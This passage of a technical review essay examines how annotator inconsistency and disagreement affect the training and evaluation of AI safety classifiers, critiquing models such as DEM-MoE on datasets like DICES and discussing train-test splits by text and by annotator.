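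The inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results rather than averaging out.

Part of this link may be arithmetic. If an annotator rates nearly everything between 85 and 100, their repeat ratings can rarely differ by more than 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. Removing any large group of annotators would also change some close votes. And if the lenient annotators' ratings reflect their real opinions, filtering them out makes the data look more consistent by discarding a point of view, a practice that Munir and colleagues criticize.

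Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot replies in which some people rated identical exchanges more than once. They classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the person had no real preference to report. One annotator, for example, rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Those two scores contain some information, because a reader could reasonably see the answer as either balanced or evasive, whereas a classifier can learn nothing from the scores for the greeting.

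### Asking people twice

Rater inconsistency can be measured by asking the same people the same questions again after a few weeks. Careless answers should change, while those based on firm opinions should stay the same. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that this check is especially useful for subjective tasks, because people can be expected to agree with themselves even where they are expected to disagree with one another.

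In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people label 96 texts as hateful or not hateful, then label them again at least two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.5% of the time. Individual consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%, although everyone had passed the attention checks. The majority label was more consistent, at 88.4%. Half of the texts switched between English and German the second time, but this did not reduce consistency.

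A second study, *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), found nearly the same rate. Sixteen people labelled 50 texts as offensive or not. The texts were all chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. When the same people labelled the texts again two weeks later, 74.4% of their answers were the same.

These figures make it possible to estimate how much disagreement is lasting. Suppose person $j$ would call a text hateful with probability $p_j$ on any given day, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average over people. One person's two answers differ with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$. Answers from two different people differ with probability $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. By the law of total variance,

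$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})=\operatorname{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]+\operatorname{Var}(p_j)$$

so dividing the rate at which people disagree with themselves by the rate at which they disagree with others gives the share of the variance that comes from individuals' wavering. The rest comes from stable differences between people.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Stable share of the variance |
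|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 64.2% | 74.5% | 29% |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |

On these estimates, less than a third of the disagreement in either study reflects lasting differences between people. The samples are small, and the offensive texts were unusually contentious. The calculation also assumes that people don't remember their first answers, and if they do, the stable share is even lower. Experts in an earlier study of abusive language agreed with their own earlier answers much more (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.49 for hate speech). They worked under closer supervision, so better working conditions may reduce some of the inconsistency.

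Some differences between annotators are clearly stable. *Jury Learning* cut the error on individual toxicity ratings by about a third by learning each annotator's habits, which would have been impossible if all disagreement were random.

A rater who changes an answer may have changed their mind rather than made an error. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Over three to five sessions, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. At a rate of 15%, any two of a person's answers to the same question would differ about a quarter of the time, much as in the studies of hateful and offensive language. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, while others changed more erratically.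 The researchers argue that AI systems should follow a considered change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

Repeating a question also cannot reveal a mistake that an annotator makes both times, such as rating the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, because the answers still look consistent. In a study of offensive language and three other tasks, Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that a text is subjective if people disagree with one another but not with themselves, and ambiguous if they do both. To test this, two researchers labelled texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with the measured consistency, and they seldom agreed with each other, so the test could not confirm the theory.

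### What wavering means for the three measures

EMD cannot distinguish lasting disagreement between people from indecision within each person. If 60 of 100 people firmly rate a text 1 and 40 firmly rate it 3, the distribution is 60/40. It is also about 60/40 if all 100 people are undecided and each has a 40% chance of answering 3 on a given day. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases, because all of them would repeat their answer in the first case and only about 52% would in the second.

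Rater inconsistency also limits how low individual-level MAE can go. If people repeat a yes-or-no answer 74.4% of the time, even a classifier given each person's exact probability of answering yes would be right at most 85% of the time. It could still be more accurate than predicting that people will repeat their previous answers.

Inconsistent ratings also make collapse harder to judge. The ratings of a typical DICES conversation have a standard deviation of 0.715. If 19% to 29% of the variance were stable, as in the two studies above, the lasting differences between annotators would have a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.38. A classifier whose predictions varied by that amount would show about half the spread of the human ratings and have a poor EMD, yet it might have lost no lasting difference of opinion. The stable share in DICES is unknown because each annotator rated each conversation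 only once. Asking some of them to rate a few dozen conversations again would give a first estimate.

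## Annotators seen in training and annotators the classifier has never met

A classifier can learn an annotator's lasting habits only from that person's ratings. Nearly everyone a deployed safety classifier affects rated none of its training data. A test on annotators seen in training may therefore overstate how much disagreement the classifier will preserve in use.

### How DEM-MoE predicts one person's rating

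DEM-MoE, the model that Xu and colleagues built, joins the embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic details into a single list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. A small network called a gate then gives each of several specialist subnetworks, or experts, a weight $p_j$:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}) \qquad \mathbf{h} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} p_j\, f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

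Softmax turns the gate's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights process the list ($k = 2$ in the Safety model). The model adds up their outputs $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ in proportion to the weights, and a final layer converts the sum into a rating.

There are as many experts as demographic groups, but no expert is assigned to a particular group. The gate is meant to learn to use the same experts for people with similar backgrounds, since they may judge texts in similar ways. Extra terms in the training loss spread the work across experts and push their outputs apart. Another term is supposed to make the gate use different experts for different demographic groups, but as printed, it increases the loss when the gate does so. This would have the opposite effect, so the sign may be a misprint.

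The classifier has the text and a new annotator's demographic details, but it could not learn an embedding for that person because its training data included none of their ratings. Xu and colleagues give all new annotators the same default embedding, which they fill with random numbers when they create the model. Two new annotators with the same demographic details therefore get the same prediction for the same text. The DICES pool contains 48 combinations of gender, race, age and education, so DEM-MoE could give any number of new people with those backgrounds at most 48 different predictions for a conversation.

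A random default does not represent an average annotator. If it happens to resemble a strict one, predictions for all newcomers will be too strict. The default also feeds into the gate, so it can change which experts process a text. A list of zeros would probably be safer, because the training loss pulls the annotator embeddings towards a distribution centred on zero.

### What the missing habits do to each measure

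In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, where 80% of each type give their typical rating, a model that has learned each person's type predicts 2.6 for strict annotators and 1.4 for lenient ones. For new annotators it has to predict 2, unless demographic details help indicate their type. Suppose half of the new annotators are women, and 60% of the women but only 40% of the men are strict. The best predictions are then 2.12 for women and 1.88 for men.

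| Annotators | Predictions | Item-level MAE | Per-item EMD | Individual-level MAE | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.6 and 1.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| New, gender known | 2.12 and 1.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| New, nothing known | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Predictions are too low for strict newcomers and too high for lenient ones, and these errors cancel in the item's average. So in every row, item-level MAE is 0, and item-level r is 1 if the model also gets the other items' averages right. But EMD and individual-level MAE rise sharply.

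The cancellation is less complete in practice. If the default embedding adds 0.3 to every prediction, item-level MAE rises to 0.3 but r does not change. When only two or three newcomers rate each text, all the raters of a given text may be strict, so the errors differ from text to text and lower r as well. The contrast between the measures should be clearest in data like DICES, where the same large group rates every item.

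A tester could restore some of the spread by giving each newcomer an embedding drawn at random from those of annotators seen in training. In the example, half of the newcomers would get a prediction of 2.6 and half 1.4, regardless of their real type. Per-item EMD would fall from 1 to 0.40, individual-level MAE would stay at 1, and average squared error would rise from 1 to 1.36. This method would help estimate what share of people would object to a text, but it would not help tune a filter to each user, because each newcomer's predictions would be based on someone else's rating habits.

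### Five rivals and five data sets

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models. One was Jury Learning, which they adapted to use ModernBERT for the text. Another, from *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), learns one embedding for each annotator and another for that person's pattern of annotations. A third, probabilistic matrix factorization, is a method from recommender systems that ignores the text and learns a list of numbers for each annotator and each item.

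| Model | Text | Annotator's identity | Demographics | Information left for a new person and a new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEM-MoE | yes | yes | yes | text and demographics |
| Jury Learning | yes | yes | yes | text and demographics |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1-8B | yes | yes | yes | text and demographics |
| Annotator and annotation embeddings | yes | yes | no | text |
| ModernBERT | yes | no | no | text |
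| Matrix factorization | no | yes | no | none |

The main test measured individual-level MAE, averaged over demographic groups, on texts outside the training data. DEM-MoE had the lowest error in every demographic category on Toxicity, in all but race on Offensiveness, and in all but gender on patient-centered communication. On Politeness, it tied with the best models for gender and education.

Fine-tuned LLaMA did best on Safety, with an MAE between 0.627 and 0.644 depending on the demographic attribute. That is only modestly better than the MAE of about 0.72 a classifier would get by rating every conversation harmless. Xu and colleagues suggest that LLaMA does well where the text matters most and demographics matter little.

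They also suggest that DEM-MoE benefits from having many ratings for each demographic profile, or combination of details, but their figures for all five data sets do not fit this suggestion well.

| Data set | Annotators | Profiles | Annotators per profile | Ratings per profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 123 | 48 | 2.6 | 897 |
| Toxicity | 17,172 | 2,523 | 6.8 | 213 |
| Politeness | 506 | 293 | 1.7 | 85 |
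| Offensiveness | 262 | 177 | 1.5 | 74 |
| Patient-centered communication | 589 | 478 | 1.2 | 16 |

Safety has by far the most ratings per profile, yet DEM-MoE performed worse than LLaMA on it. DEM-MoE did well on patient-centered communication, which has the fewest. Xu and colleagues give 44 ratings per profile for Politeness, but they seem to have swapped the total number of ratings for Politeness with the total for Offensiveness. *Beyond Demographics*, which uses the same two data sets, gives the totals the other way round, and its totals match the number of ratings per text.

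The number of annotators per profile may matter more. In patient-centered communication, at least 367 of the 589 annotators have a demographic profile that nobody else shares. Because such a profile identifies one person, a model can use it to learn that person's habits, which improves its score on annotators seen in training but would not help with new ones.

### The comparison of familiar and new annotators

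In a separate analysis, Xu and colleagues used item-level r, item-level MAE and EMD to score the models on annotators seen in training and on new ones. They report that DEM-MoE matched or beat Jury Learning, ModernBERT and matrix factorization on every data set and for both kinds of annotator. Its gains over Jury Learning were in r and MAE on Safety, and in EMD on Offensiveness and patient-centered communication. They give the results in a chart and a written summary, without a table of values.

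A single model's EMD is expected to get much worse for new annotators while its item-level scores barely change. These results do not show whether that happened, because the summary ranks different models against one another. DEM-MoE could beat Jury Learning on new annotators even if both models had lost nearly all the variation between people.

ModernBERT can serve as a baseline because its prediction for a text doesn't depend on the annotator. Any difference between its scores on familiar and new annotators must therefore come from the annotators themselves or from how many there are. If its EMD were 0.08 higher for new annotators and DEM-MoE's were 0.25 higher, roughly 0.17 of DEM-MoE's increase would be due to the missing embeddings.

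The small number of new annotators per text is another obstacle. Xu and colleagues report that 87% of the annotators in patient-centered communication and 92% of those in Offensiveness appear in both the training and test data. If the rest are new and rate as many texts as the others, test texts would have fewer than one new annotator on average. Of the texts with at least one, about 80% to 85% in patient-centered communication and about 70% in Offensiveness would have exactly one.

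When each text has only one annotator, item-level MAE, per-item EMD and individual-level MAE all equal the gap between one prediction and one rating. Per-item EMD then doesn't measure disagreement, and pooled EMD measures it poorly anyway. The EMD gains reported on these two data sets are therefore weak evidence that DEM-MoE preserves disagreement among new annotators.

On Safety, an overlap of 85% would leave about 19 new annotators and 104 familiar ones. That is enough to measure disagreement, but small groups inflate EMD. If the population splits 60/40 on a text, even a perfect prediction of that split would have an expected EMD of 0.18 for the new group and 0.08 for the familiar one.

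### An overlap that DICES should not allow

The 85% figure is puzzling. Xu and colleagues say they split the data by item, so no text appears in both the training and test sets. But every DICES annotator rated every conversation, and Xu and colleagues count all 123 annotators, so the annotator overlap should be 100% however they divided the conversations. *Beyond Demographics* also split DICES-350 by item and states that every annotator in its test set was also in its training set.

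The other overlaps are also lower than a random split by item would produce. An Offensiveness annotator rated about 50 comments. If 80% of comments are randomly assigned to training, the chance that none of an annotator's 50 comments are included is $0.2^{50}$, which is effectively zero. Keeping whole batches of texts together could explain new annotators in the other data sets, but not in DICES, which has no separate batches.

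One possible explanation is that Xu and colleagues tested on all the annotators but trained only on those left after removing the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues flagged as unreliable. The remaining 104 make up 84.6% of the pool, which rounds to 85%. No source confirms this explanation, and the match may be a coincidence.

If that is what happened, the new annotators in the Safety test are the people who rushed or gave every conversation the same label. A model would predict their ratings poorly however well it generalized, because those ratings have little to do with the text. Comparing ModernBERT's scores for the two groups would help show this.

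### Splits by text, by person and by both

How a tester splits the data determines which kind of generalization the test measures. If the tester sets aside 35 of the 350 DICES conversations and 12 of the 123 annotators, the 43,050 ratings fall into four parts.

| | 111 familiar annotators | 12 new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 315 familiar conversations | 34,965 ratings | 3,780 ratings |
| 35 new conversations | 3,885 ratings | 420 ratings |

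A model trained on the 34,965 ratings at the top left can be tested on any of the other three parts. *UNISON* (2026), which predicts how people will score items, uses the same four-way division. It divides users and items independently, assigning 80% of each to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. It describes new users with new items as the most challenging case. This case is also the closest to deployment, where a safety classifier receives new texts from new people.

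Some studies hold out individual ratings rather than whole annotators or texts. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tests models that predict individual annotators' labels. It holds out 5% of the ratings but keeps at least one rating for every annotator and every text in training, because its algorithms require this. Such a test shows how well a model fills gaps in a table of ratings, but not how well it predicts the ratings of annotators who were absent from training.

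Splitting by annotator alone is also a more lenient test than it looks, because a model can be tested on posts it saw in training. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses this split to test generalization to new annotators. Each annotator appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but the same post can appear in all three.

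On DICES, a model could exploit this by memorizing each conversation's average rating from the 111 training annotators. Given a reliability of 0.241 for a single rating, the expected correlation between those averages and the averages of the 12 new annotators is 0.88, close to the highest possible r of 0.89 against 12 people. A model could therefore score well on new annotators without understanding language.

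The strictest test leaves only 420 ratings, from 12 people per conversation. To get more, the tester can divide the 123 annotators into ten groups of 12 or 13, train ten models that each leave out one group, and have each model predict the ratings of the group it left out. For each conversation, the tester can then use EMD to compare all 123 predictions with all 123 ratings, and every prediction is for an annotator the model has never met. The models should all use the same kind of default, such as a list of zeros, because ten different random defaults could make predictions vary between groups for reasons unrelated to the people in them.

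This design also allows a fairer comparison with familiar annotators. The tester can train one more model on everyone's ratings of the training conversations, then compare its predictions with the ten models' predictions for the same people and the same new conversations. Because the groups have the same members, neither carelessness nor sampling noise can explain a difference in EMD.

### Whether demographics can replace personal data

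*Beyond Demographics* directly compared splits by item and by annotator. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on five data sets, including DICES-350 without the flagged annotators. Besides the text, some versions received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some an identity number, and some both. They trained each version 30 times and measured how well it predicted individual ratings, counting rare and common ratings equally.

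For new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, demographic details improved predictions a little, and identity numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identity number made no substantial difference. For new annotators, all of these gains were negligible. An identity number absent from the training data can't help, but demographic details could have helped if the model had learned a general link between background and opinion.

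To find out why, the researchers compared annotators seen in training who had unique demographic profiles with those who had common ones. Demographic details helped most for annotators with unique profiles and did not consistently help for the others, so the model had apparently used the details to identify individuals.

The study also measured the EMD between predicted and actual distributions for annotators seen in training. Identity numbers reduced it for the texts on which annotators disagreed most. On every data set except Offensiveness, the model then did almost as well on these texts as on those with more agreement. This reduction would probably disappear for new annotators, since identity numbers did not improve predictions for them. *Beyond Demographics* also notes that in *You Are What You Annotate*, models with annotator embeddings did no better on unseen annotators than a model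 that used only the text.

These findings are limited because all the annotators were in the United States, the study used only four demographic attributes, and nearly all the experiments used one family of models. DEM-MoE is designed to use demographics more effectively than a language model that reads them as text. Its best result was on Toxicity, where most test annotators may have been new, given the reported overlap of 40%, and where profiles are less often unique. This result is the most promising sign that its structure helps with new annotators. However, Toxicity also has far more data than the other datasets, and two of the competing models did so poorly there that Xu and colleagues tuned additional settings.

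*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. Its training loss includes a penalty for mispredicting how much an item's ratings vary, which counteracts the collapse that squared error encourages. On DICES, its predicted disagreement correlated with actual disagreement at 0.75, and race and age had the most weight. Xu and colleagues also found that race was the strongest demographic predictor in DICES, with a regression coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for age, gender and education.

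A correlation of 0.75 is much higher than the 0.3 to 0.45 that Zhang and Çöltekin got from text alone on other data, though DICES has many more ratings per item and so gives a less noisy target. The higher correlation does not establish that DiADEM works for new people, because how much people disagree about a text depends partly on the text, and a model can predict that without predicting who will take which side.

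*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) examines language models that receive annotators' demographic attributes in the prompt and reports that adding more attributes can reduce agreement with human ratings. Agreement was already low without any demographic details, with kappa between 0.10 and 0.28 in the five baseline results.

### Learning from a newcomer's first ratings

A more direct solution is to ask the new person for a few ratings. Suppose that 20% of the variance in people's ratings of the same text comes from general harshness, and the other 80% from everything else, including wavering. If someone's first $k$ ratings are on average $d$ points above the typical ratings of those texts, the best linear estimate of that person's harshness is

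$$\frac{k}{k+4}\,d$$

The 4 is the ratio of 80% to 20%. A newcomer who rates four texts one point higher than average would therefore get predictions half a point above average, which is sensible because four high ratings may be partly chance.

| Ratings from the newcomer | Weight on the observed gap | Share of variance predicted | Spread of predictions relative to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
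| 1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 14% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 19% | 0.43 |

An annotator's first ten ratings recover most of what harshness can explain, and 40 more add little. But even with unlimited ratings, predictions based on harshness alone would have less than half the spread of the real ratings. Improving on this requires learning what a person thinks about particular subjects. In PluriHarms, showing a language model a few of a person's own ratings on similar prompts seemed to capture some of that.

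*UNISON* also adapts to new annotators without retraining the whole model. It splits the items each new annotator has scored into two sets, fits a small set of personal parameters to one, and predicts the scores in the other. Keeping the sets separate matters in any such test, because predicting a rating the model has already been given should not count as a success.

*L2CU* (2026) instead groups the training annotators into a few profiles based on their labelling patterns, not their demographics, and matches each new user to one. The method treats each pattern as a set of errors, which makes sense when there is a correct answer. For harm ratings, the same procedure could group people by what they object to, without assuming that any group is mistaken. Everyone matched to the same profile would still get the same predictions, so some differences of opinion would be lost.

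Ratings from people with similar demographics are a poor substitute for a person's own ratings. In a small trial on patient-centered communication, Xu and colleagues gave language models three example ratings, which in some versions came from annotators who matched the target person's demographics. The largest model did better without examples than any model did with them.

However, people may not want to read and rate disturbing texts before they can use a chatbot, and a developer would learn little about an individual from texts that nearly everyone rates the same. The developer would need a short list of mild but divisive examples.

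### The objection that demographic prediction stereotypes people

DEM-MoE has no personal ratings from newcomers, so it makes the same predictions for everyone with the same profile. This is the main ethical objection to the method, and Xu and colleagues raise a version of it. They warn that simulating ratings from demographic details can produce stereotyped group profiles, and that the model's outputs may reflect a group's general tendency rather than a person's own view. They are most concerned about people who belong to several groups, because the model does not explicitly represent such combinations and often has few ratings from these people.

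A single prediction per group could be very misleading in DICES. The Asian women, for example, agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and giving them all the same rating would hide their disagreement.

Leaving demographics out also has a drawback, because predictions for new annotators then follow the average of the training pool. In *Jury Learning*, the model that gave one score per comment was least accurate for Black annotators. A developer who wants to know whether a text offends the people it targets needs some estimate of that group's view.

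The objection is therefore strongest when a system makes decisions about individuals, such as hiding a text from one user because of that user's race or age. Estimating the average view of a group is easier to defend if the estimate is accurate. A tester can check this by shuffling the demographic profiles among the new annotators. If the predictions are no worse with shuffled profiles, the profiles added nothing and there is no case for using them. The tester should also compare the spread of predictions within each group with the spread of the group's real ratings.

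*Jury Learning* avoids part of the problem by using annotators from the training data as jurors. A jury with six women contains six real annotators, whose predicted ratings can differ. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, moderators who used the system chose juries more diverse than the full pool of annotators, and this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. The method needs enough annotators from each group. In DICES, which averages 2.6 annotators per profile, a jury could represent women or older people reasonably well, but for many narrower combinations it would depend on one or two people.
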